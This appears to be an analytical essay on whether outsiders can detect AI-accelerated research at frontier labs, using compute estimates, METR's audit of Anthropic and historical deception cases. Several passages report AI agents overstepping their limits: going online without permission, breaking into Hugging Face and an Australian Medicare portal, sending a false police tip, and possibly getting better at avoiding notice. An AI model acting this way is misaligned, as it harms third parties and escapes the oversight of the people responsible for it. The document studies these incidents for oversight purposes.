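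OpenAI had enough spare compute to run a very large number of agents on a single safety test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI also let some of them reason for far longer than its customers' models can. Outsiders still can't estimate how many chips this took, because they don't know how many agents ran at once and OpenAI removed some quantities from METR's report as intellectual property.

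The agents were also taking a test, not doing AI research. A careful developer would test every strong model this way, whether or not automation was speeding up its research. The break-in proves that OpenAI had a powerful unreleased model, but it is only weak evidence of accelerating research, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 to 1.2.

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had paused limited internal use of a model built for long tasks after seeing new kinds of failure that its tests had missed.

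The searches for similar incidents produced rare figures on the total volume of agent activity. OpenAI reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Anthropic first checked more than 141,000 test runs, and on July 30 it disclosed that several models, including an unreleased research model, had gained unauthorized access to real systems (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes a much larger search.

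These totals are weak evidence about research. Practice attempts in reinforcement learning probably make up most of the billions. A run can also last anywhere from seconds to days, so the two companies' figures aren't comparable.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The agents proved that a fluid starting at rest, pushed by a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

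OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", which had been in training only since August 28. A group of about 10,000 agents running at once found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Many of them presumably worked on it for less time, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems after a team of nearly 100 had solved a related problem in about 50 hours.

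Outsiders can estimate the cost from the amount of text the agents wrote, which was about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems OpenAI tried. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at $6.5 million. OpenAI executives said the solution had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

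OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 come to about $137 million a day, or roughly $500 million over 88 hours. At Astra's prices, the effort would have used about 3% of that. The internal model may cost several times more to run, but even then the company could probably have allocated the chips without its customers or electricity supplier noticing.

Ten thousand agents running day and night do 30,000 eight-hour workdays of work every day. At the August rate of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, and again assuming 2,000 researchers, OpenAI's research staff would normally use about 6,200 agent-workdays a day. The company could therefore put roughly five times its usual amount of agent research labor on one problem, and it did so within days of hearing a rumor that somebody else had solved two of the prize problems.

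The proof's implications for AI research are much less clear. A mathematical problem has an exact statement, and a computer can check the answer. OpenAI's agents took 17 hours to translate this proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and verify it. An idea for training a better model needs experiments, whose results can be ambiguous. People also chose the problems, decided when to move the agents, and gave them the earlier solution to build on. The proof is strong evidence that the model can reason through very hard problems, but reasoning may not be what limits the speed of AI research.

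### A discovery from a single session

Another unreleased model, internal to Anthropic, used a tiny fraction of the compute to discover a faster algorithm for the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and for decades nobody had found a method with a smaller exponent. The new algorithm reduces the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*). It also gives a faster way to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.

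An Anthropic employee had been using the model to investigate open problems in the theory of cryptography. The model's task was to check and improve some existing constructions, but it developed the new algorithm instead, in one session with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the algorithm.

The session produced 16 million tokens, about 1/8,000 of the Navier–Stokes total. Those tokens would cost $800 at GPT-6 Astra's prices, though Anthropic's model may be priced quite differently.

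Designing algorithms is closer to AI research than fluid dynamics is, since software progress depends partly on better algorithms. But this one has no obvious practical use. For a list of a billion numbers, the smaller exponent saves

1,000,000,000^(2 − 1.9992) ≈ 1.017

or less than 2% of the steps, and the new method's extra overhead would probably cost far more than that. A company could produce a string of such results without training its models any more efficiently. Outsiders also don't know how many similar sessions led nowhere, or whether Anthropic's researchers use the same model for their own work.

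### How late the news arrives

OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution three days after its agents found it. Incidents usually take much longer to become public, partly because the company may not know about them.

On June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, 54 days later. The company waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email about a day and a half later. Information Age reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Albanese then revealed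 the breach himself and complained to OpenAI's chief executive.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in and announced it within days, but didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI didn't know either. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer to ask whether its data had been affected. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents were involved until July 20.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team noticed agents going online without permission in late May. It also reports that a security alert on June 27 led staff to agents that were exchanging messages, but the staff decided the test could continue.

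Anthropic had a similar delay. In October it reported that in July its Claude Haiku 4.5 model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police complained that Anthropic had taken about two months to detect and report the incident. Haiku 4.5 was already public, so the case reveals careless internal use but no hidden capability.

| Event | Date in 2026 | What outsiders learned, and when | Delay |
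|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents start exchanging messages without permission | May 12 | OpenAI describes the early activity, August 5 | 85 days |
| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal | June 19 | Email to the agency, September 10 | 83 days |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 | The break-in, July 16 | 5 days |
| | | OpenAI's responsibility, July 21 | 10 days |
| | | The number of agents, August 26 | 46 days |
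| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Report to the police | About two months |
| OpenAI's agents solve Navier–Stokes | September 5 | Announcement, September 8 | 3 days |
| Anthropic's model finds the 3SUM algorithm | Not published | Paper, October 5 | Unknown |

The Medicare delay of 83 days is slightly longer than the whole of the faster explosion in Forethought's examples.

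The three days for Navier–Stokes shouldn't be taken as typical of announced results. OpenAI believed that rivals had the same solution, so it had a strong reason to hurry. Anthropic shared the 3SUM algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September under a confidentiality agreement, but their paper doesn't give the date of the session, so the model could have found the algorithm days or months earlier.

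Another pair of results illustrates why an announcement gives only the latest date by which a model could do something. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how long some computing problems must take to solve. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) dates OpenAI's paper October 17, with a revision on October 25, and Anthropic's October 26. The two companies may have found this at almost the same time, or one may have had an unpublished result until it learned that the other was about to publish.

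### The selection problem

Incidents and announcements both give a lopsided sample of what happens inside a company. For incidents, the bias comes from two filters:

incidents made public = agent runs × chance that a run goes wrong × chance that it comes to light

A company can change either chance without changing how much research its agents do. After July, OpenAI isolated its agents more strictly and monitored them more closely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this made each run one-tenth as likely to go wrong while the number of runs tripled. Public incidents would fall by 70%, so a count of incidents is a poor measure of activity.

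The third term can make the count rise at the wrong time. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on September 16, along with a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A month later it disclosed four others, including two that it rated "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. A monthly count of disclosures would have surged in the autumn, mainly because OpenAI had started looking harder for incidents.

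Most misbehavior never becomes public as a separate case. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four cases of models reaching the open internet, about one per 120 million. Parekh quotes a late September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, and that the problem was "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has also documented dozens of incidents across the major companies and wants every company to keep systematic logs. If companies also published how many runs each log covered, outsiders could at least distinguish a rise in activity from a rise in the failure rate.

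Announced results have the opposite bias because companies choose to publish their successes. A success is still evidence of what a model can do, and a computer-checked proof is correct however many failures came before it. But outsiders can't work out how often the model succeeds, which matters more for research, where a company needs steady progress at a reasonable price. OpenAI used 170 billion of its 300 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes. It reported one other success, on a related fluid problem, and didn't say how close the agents had come to solving the rest before it reassigned them.

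The subject of a result affects whether a company publishes it. A mathematical proof brings prestige and reveals little, whereas publishing a better way to train models would help competitors, which is also a common reason for withholding models. Outsiders are therefore least likely to see the discoveries that would reveal the most about automated research.

A computer-checked solution to a famous problem by an unreleased model still justifies a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 to 2. A developer with such a model has a much better research assistant than the public record suggests, and will probably use it. The ratio can't be much higher because people may have built the model without much help from AI, as Anthropic said of Mythos Preview. This estimate is a judgment, since nobody outside the companies has compared a company's announced proofs with its internal pace of research.

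The absence of incidents is much weaker evidence than an incident. One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face break-in a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". A year without incidents could mean that a company had cut back its internal agents, but it could equally mean that the company had improved its security or that the agents had become better at avoiding notice.

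## A test in 2026 at Anthropic of what the public record showed

Most of the likelihood ratios so far have been judgments, because outsiders rarely find out whether they were right about a company. The best check to date came on November 5, 2026, when METR published its assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR used internal data, so its findings can test what people had already concluded from public evidence.

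### What METR could see

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, or about half a year's work for one person. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

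The benchmark scores covered unreleased models as well as public ones. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected. METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic decided which non-public information METR could publish.

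Anthropic didn't pay METR for the work, though it supplied free tokens. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized the redactions, which is a reason to suspect it would understate its complaints.

### How much faster Anthropic was improving

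Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear instructions and gradable results. METR said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. A year of progress at the earlier pace would take about nine months at 1.3 times that pace and four months at 3 times. AP (2026) reported only that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

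Progress was already fast during METR's baseline period, nearly all of which came after the 90% acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024. If both increases applied to Anthropic, the company would now be improving its models about 3.6 times as fast as in early 2024. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI measured the best score from any developer.

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index like this has to compare models that took different tests. Epoch's method, which Ho and colleagues set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assumes that

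score on a test = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (model's capability − test's difficulty)))

where s is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. Analysts know only the scores, and they look for the capabilities and difficulties that fit all of them best.

The formula stretches differences near the top of a test. With s set to 1, going from 50% to 53% takes 0.12 units of capability, while going from 95% to 98% takes 0.95, about eight times as much. A few badly marked questions can therefore change the index a lot once models approach full marks. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to that point.

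On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, it got estimates from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

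The estimate also drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Neither explanation is clearly better on the published evidence, which is a good reason to take the 1.3 at the bottom of METR's range seriously.

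### Why the unreleased models mattered

From public models alone, an outsider could argue that Anthropic had made one large jump with Mythos Preview and then gone back to its old pace. This was hard to settle because a single jump and a lasting acceleration can look the same for months. The table compares an 8-point jump with a permanent doubling of the pace, assuming the index normally rises by 15 points a year.

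| Months since the change | Points above the old trend after one jump | Points above the old trend if the pace doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 15 |

After six months the two are almost identical. After a year they are seven points apart, which is about the width of Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro. An outsider would need several models from late in the year to tell the two apart, and a company is most likely to still be holding those models back.

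METR had scores for Anthropic's internal models, and it could date even a model that was never released by the day most employees got access to it. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models' scores no longer fit a single jump. Those scores also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9, an increase well within the margin of error. They were more valuable as evidence that the faster pace had lasted.

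### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but said this was substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The interviews showed no consensus among Anthropic's staff on AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas because AI did the setup. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Tadepalli's estimate that AI's share was less than half counts the extra compute Anthropic used for research. It doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because a company can use much more compute for experiments without making its main training runs grow any faster.

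METR also found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers told METR they saw "signs of life", so this could change soon. For now, the acceleration seems to come mostly from people working with AI.

A doubling overall would mean that those people had become much more productive. Cotra (2026) works through this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She starts from the fact that models improve through both better software and more training compute. If each normally contributes half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times as fast.

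To infer researchers' productivity from software progress, Cotra uses a rule like Greenblatt's but gives researchers and experiment compute equal weight. Under this rule, productivity has to rise by the square of the gain in software progress, or four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that Anthropic would need a productivity gain of roughly tenfold by now, though she thinks it could be substantially more or less.

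In October, Anthropic staff voting by emoji in informal Slack polls said their best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The figure is close to Cotra's tenfold, but Anthropic had estimated in April that doubling overall progress would take about a fortyfold gain, ten times the fourfold gain its staff were then reporting. Either that estimate was far too high or a twelvefold gain is not enough to explain a doubling.

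### What outsiders had concluded earlier

In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd reviewed the public evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and decided it was too early to tell. He thought Mythos Preview's jump was most likely a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested it was about five times larger.

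Todd also thought Anthropic's staff were overstating how much AI helped them. An earlier METR study had found that software engineers greatly overestimated their own gains, and the heaviest users of AI were the most likely to answer Anthropic's survey. He preferred Greenblatt's estimate that researchers had become 1.6 times as productive, and converted this to a speedup in overall progress of about 1.2 times.

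He listed some indicators to watch over the next three months. One was whether the next one or two big releases would also be above trend. Later public models were not above trend. By September, the best score on Epoch AI's public index was rising at about the pace Anthropic had measured before Mythos Preview. Another was whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing about tenfold a year or slow towards OpenAI's three- or fourfold. It grew by 47% in the third quarter, which is 4.7-fold a year and much closer to OpenAI's rate. Anyone who followed these two indicators would have become more doubtful about an acceleration during the months when METR was finding evidence of one.

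Benchmark comparisons also gave outsiders less independent evidence than they seemed to. Todd contrasted Anthropic's index, where Mythos Preview was far above trend, with outside estimates that it was in line with the trend on Epoch's index. A reader replied that both came from the same Anthropic scores, converted from one scale to the other.

In May, Jack Clark used mostly public information in *Import AI 455* to forecast when AI research could happen with no human involvement. He put the chance at 60% or more by the end of 2028, and did not expect it in 2026. His evidence included many tests of research skills. In one, which asks a model to make a small training program run faster, Anthropic's models improved from a 2.9-fold speedup in May 2025 to a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. In another, where AI systems fine-tune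 small models, the best systems scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for human teams.

Such scores are good evidence that AI could do more of the work, but Clark didn't try to convert them into a speed-up. He is a co-founder of Anthropic, so what he knew privately may have influenced which public evidence he chose to trust.

Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early that year, predicted that the length of tasks AI could complete would grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute.

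METR had also been an outsider for most of the year. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, with a small amount of extra information from the company. It concluded that the model was consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, though the tasks were too easy to find the model's limits. Five months later, with far more data, it estimated a doubling. Progress made in between may explain some of the difference, and Mythos 5 could have been on a trend that was already steeper than METR realized.

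| Date in 2026 | Source | Access to internal data | Estimate of overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Todd | None | About 1.2 |
| Forecast for the year | Greenblatt | Not an Anthropic employee | 1.15 to 1.3 |
| June | METR | A little | Roughly on trend |
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Full | Less than 2 |
| Late September | Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 | Full | At least 1.5 |
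| November | METR | Extensive | About 2, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

The outsiders' estimates were low, but METR's findings don't quite prove them wrong. Todd and Greenblatt estimated AI's contribution, while METR's figure of two covers every cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. At the bottom of METR's range, the same share gives 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's forecast. AI's contribution may also have grown between the spring and October.

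If the outsiders made a mistake, the main one was probably that they discounted what Anthropic's staff said too heavily. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour. If he had accepted the fourfold figure, his own rule would have given him about 1.75 in April.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that many forecasters changed their timelines after the METR report, so the public record had not settled the question for them. Mowshowitz changed his mind only a little, because he had already taken the companies' warnings seriously. He thinks people should have treated those warnings as evidence of what the companies were seeing internally.

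### What Anthropic said in August

In August, the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported this to investors as early signs of acceleration.

METR read a private version of the report, and Brinsa reports how it differed from the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

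The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to 2. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would be true whether the factor was 1.2 or 1.97. A reader who took it to mean about 1.5 would have thought that a year of earlier progress now took eight months, when Anthropic's indicator implied about six. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

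The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. The public learned of that possibility 113 days after July 15.

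Cotra thinks Anthropic has since crossed the threshold, while the company said in its November filing only that it "may imminently" do so. They may disagree about the starting point as well as the current speed. METR notes that Anthropic made relatively slow progress for a while before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. The policy compares progress with the fastest earlier rate, so doubling the average rate might not be enough.

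METR had made a similar criticism of the same part of Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk was very low, but said the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish that. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research long before it automated all of it.

### What the redactions hide

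Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say where a removal affected a conclusion, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe. These included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Readers can therefore examine the benchmark trend, but not much else. They can't separate software progress from growth in compute, because Anthropic withheld the estimates of algorithmic progress, and they can't judge METR's reasons for giving AI 80% of the credit. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw nothing obvious that would stop Anthropic's research from speeding up further in the coming year. Readers can't check this finding either, though it may be the most important one for anyone planning ahead.

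Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would be very useful to a rival. But the redactions would also suit a company that didn't want its numbers questioned, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

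Anthropic doesn't redact everything it has the right to. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), the company could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but made no redactions. The review covered the risk of models acting against the company's wishes and was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Evidence about research speed is probably more commercially sensitive.

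Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it, so the full version might not settle the matter.

Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safe, before METR had reached any conclusion.

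### How far one cooperative company is a guide

METR's assessment is much better evidence than any external sign on its own. A likelihood ratio of 5 to 10 seems reasonable for the finding that progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. That ratio would raise an outsider's estimate of the chance of acceleration from 20% to between 56% and 71%. The ratio shouldn't be much higher, because some reasonable versions of the benchmark analysis show almost no acceleration and METR's other evidence is mostly hidden.

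The case is discouraging for outside detection. Anthropic publishes more about its use of AI in research than most developers do, and forecasters studied the company closely, yet several of the best-informed expected a speed-up well below METR's central estimate. Outsiders would probably do worse with a company that disclosed less. Such a company would also be less likely to give METR access, so audits that depend on consent will tend to miss the developers that most need auditing.

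Estimating how often external signs mislead people would require examining more than one company, including several whose research had accelerated and several whose research had not, all in the same way. Google DeepMind, which reported no significant acceleration in October, could be a contrasting case, but no outside group has published a comparable assessment of its internal data.

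## How easily a developer could hide or explain away the signs

The outsiders who underestimated Anthropic's progress in 2026 did so because they used figures that were accurate but incomplete. As far as anyone knows, Anthropic did not lie to them. A developer's research can speed up unnoticed because ordinary noise hides the change, because the company's explanations are true but leave things out, or because the company deliberately deceives people, which is the only one of the three that requires a conspiracy.

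### Noise and incomplete explanations

According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, OpenAI's research agents completed 3.1 workdays for every human workday in August 2026 and 5.7 in November. If the agents used 6% of OpenAI's compute in August, as in the earlier rough estimate, and their use grew in step with their hours, it would have risen from 6 units to 11 for every 100 units of compute the company had in August. A fleet that triples every year would have grown from 100 units to about 132 over the same months. The new chips could have covered the agents' extra work six times over, so OpenAI would not have had to take compute from customers or hide anything.

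An incomplete explanation can hide a larger change from the public, even if everyone involved is honest about the part they know. When a developer attributes tighter usage limits to rising demand, the employee who writes the announcement may know that customers are sending more requests but not know how many chips the research teams kept.

Developers also choose what to measure. Pistillo and colleagues find that they disclose automation voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own metrics. Anthropic reports the share of research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, while OpenAI reports agent workdays. Nobody can tell from these two measures which company has automated more. The reports developers publish with new models don't help much, because they describe the model rather than how the company organizes its research.

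It is also unclear how much the law requires. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) examines whether and how far the European Union's main AI law applies to models a company uses only internally.

### What deception would cost

A company that wanted to deceive people would find some signs much cheaper to hide than others. The last column is a judgment.

| Sign | Main cost of hiding it | Outsiders with their own records | Difficulty |
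|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and code | Some prestige and some recruits | Almost none | Very easy |
| Hiring | Salaries for people the company doesn't need | Former staff, recruiters | Easy |
| How a site uses its power | Little | The utility and the site's owner | Easy |
| Unreleased models | Lost sales | Staff, some outside testers | Easy but expensive |
| Cuts in service | Lost customers | Every customer, cloud partners | Hard if the cut is sudden |
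| Incidents | Lawsuits and lost trust | Any organization the agents break into | Hard once someone else notices |
| Spending and chip orders | Lawsuits and possible prosecution | Suppliers, auditors, lenders | Very hard |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion. If withholding its best model reduced sales by a tenth, it would lose roughly $1.7 billion a quarter. Keeping 200 researchers it no longer needed, at $100,000 a month each, would cost roughly $60 million a quarter, and withholding papers would cost almost nothing.

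The number of people who would have to stay silent matters as much as the money. If each of n people has an independent chance p of revealing a secret in a given year, then

chance that the secret lasts a year = (1 − p)^n

If each person who knows a secret independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, a secret shared by 20 people has an 82% chance of lasting the year, and one shared by 500 people has less than a 1% chance. Real secrets last longer because colleagues share the same loyalties and fear the same penalties. But insiders do talk, as when more than two dozen people spoke to Axios about unreleased models and somebody leaked OpenAI's accounts.

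Insiders have also exposed ordinary corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied all the reported cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that detection relied on employees, journalists and industry regulators rather than on investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI researcher who thinks the public is in danger has a strong motive to speak, but may also own valuable shares, which would be a reason to keep quiet.

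### How outsiders exposed earlier deceptions

Volkswagen is a good case for judging how long a large company can deceive a regulator that is actively checking. In 2006 its engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market and realized that it could not both meet the new emissions limits and sell well. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they wrote software that recognized the standard, published test cycle and fully turned on the emissions controls only during a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

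Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap in March 2014 by measuring emissions on the road. Regulators then spent 18 months asking Volkswagen for an explanation, and its employees supplied data that pointed to innocent mechanical problems. The company admitted cheating in early September 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*. That November, regulators also accused Volkswagen of cheating with its larger engines in model years 2014 to 2016, and EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that the company then admitted it had done so since 2009.

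The penalties and settlements announced by January 2017 came to about $20 billion, or roughly $34,000 for each of the 590,000 cars. The risk of such costs had not stopped the people involved, who presumably expected to get away with it.

North Korea's plutonium came to light much faster. In May 1992 the country gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, a list of its nuclear material, including about 100 grams of plutonium that it said it had separated in a single operation. Inspectors took samples, and by July they had found that the plutonium, the waste and the declared history of the fuel did not match, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history, former inspectors recall that North Korea had agreed to the sampling without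 knowing how much it could reveal.

The inspectors couldn't tell from the mismatch whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing from the list, and North Korea refused them access to two sites where they might have found out. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994) later estimated that the country might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms, or 60 to 130 times what it had declared.

Iran hid its work for longer. Press reports in August 2002 described a large underground site at Natanz, and Iran declared its two enrichment plants there when the head of the IAEA visited the following February. Around the same time, another country confirmed, after repeated questions, that it had sold Iran uranium in 1991. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (June 6, 2003) adds that inspectors found that one of the uranium cylinders was lighter than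 Iran had declared. Iran blamed leaking valves for the missing 1.9 kilograms.

Iran had in fact used that uranium to test centrifuges, machines for enriching uranium, at a workshop in Tehran. Before inspectors returned there in August 2003, somebody had removed walls and repainted much of the complex, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*. The inspectors' samples still contained particles of enriched uranium that matched nothing on Iran's list. Iran said the particles had come in on imported parts. The IAEA was still checking this explanation in November, when a later report under the same title recorded Iran's admission that it had been developing centrifuges for 18 years. By then the IAEA had established that Iran had concealed the work, but it had not established why and had found no evidence that the work belonged to a weapons program.

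| What was hidden | Outside record that exposed it | Time until outsiders had the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's cheating software, from model year 2009 | University measurements on the road, March 2014 | About 5 years |
| Plutonium missing from North Korea's list of May 1992 | Chemical analysis of samples, July 1992 | About 2 months |
| Iran's uranium import of 1991 | The seller's confirmation, by February 2003 | 11 to 12 years |
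| Iran's centrifuge program, from about 1985 | Press reports, August 2002 | About 17 years |

These cases probably understate how long deception usually lasts, because cases that are still secret can't be included. Only the North Korean mismatch appeared within 81 days, the length of Forethought's faster intelligence explosion, and detecting it required inspectors on site with samples.

Volkswagen and Iran both lied by giving dull technical explanations. A false explanation of this kind sounds just like a true but incomplete one, so outsiders can't tell from a company's statement alone whether the company is deceiving them. In each case, regulators needed a record that the deceiver did not control.

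### Goodhart's law

The Volkswagen engineers could defeat the official test because they knew exactly what it was. This is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

The law also holds without fraud. To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites measure particle pollution only once every six days, on dates it publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite readings to compare pollution on those days with pollution on the days in between. It was 1.6% lower on monitored days, and more than 7% lower in counties that had recently come close to the legal limit. The gap disappeared when a monitor stopped operating, and sites that measured every day had no gap.

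Local governments seem to have openly caused part of the gap. Zou found that cities were 10% more likely to issue public warnings, which ask residents to pollute less, on days when the monitors were running.

AI developers would have similar reasons to manage any sign that investors or regulators watched. If analysts began to treat tighter usage limits as evidence of automated research, a developer could avoid tightening them and accept a shortage somewhere less visible. Suppose a sign appears in 40% of quarters when automation is accelerating research and 20% of quarters when it isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. If developers whose research is accelerating learn to avoid the sign half the time, it appears in 20% of quarters either way and the ratio falls to 1. Ratios based on the events of 2025 and 2026 may therefore be too high for later years, when more people are watching.

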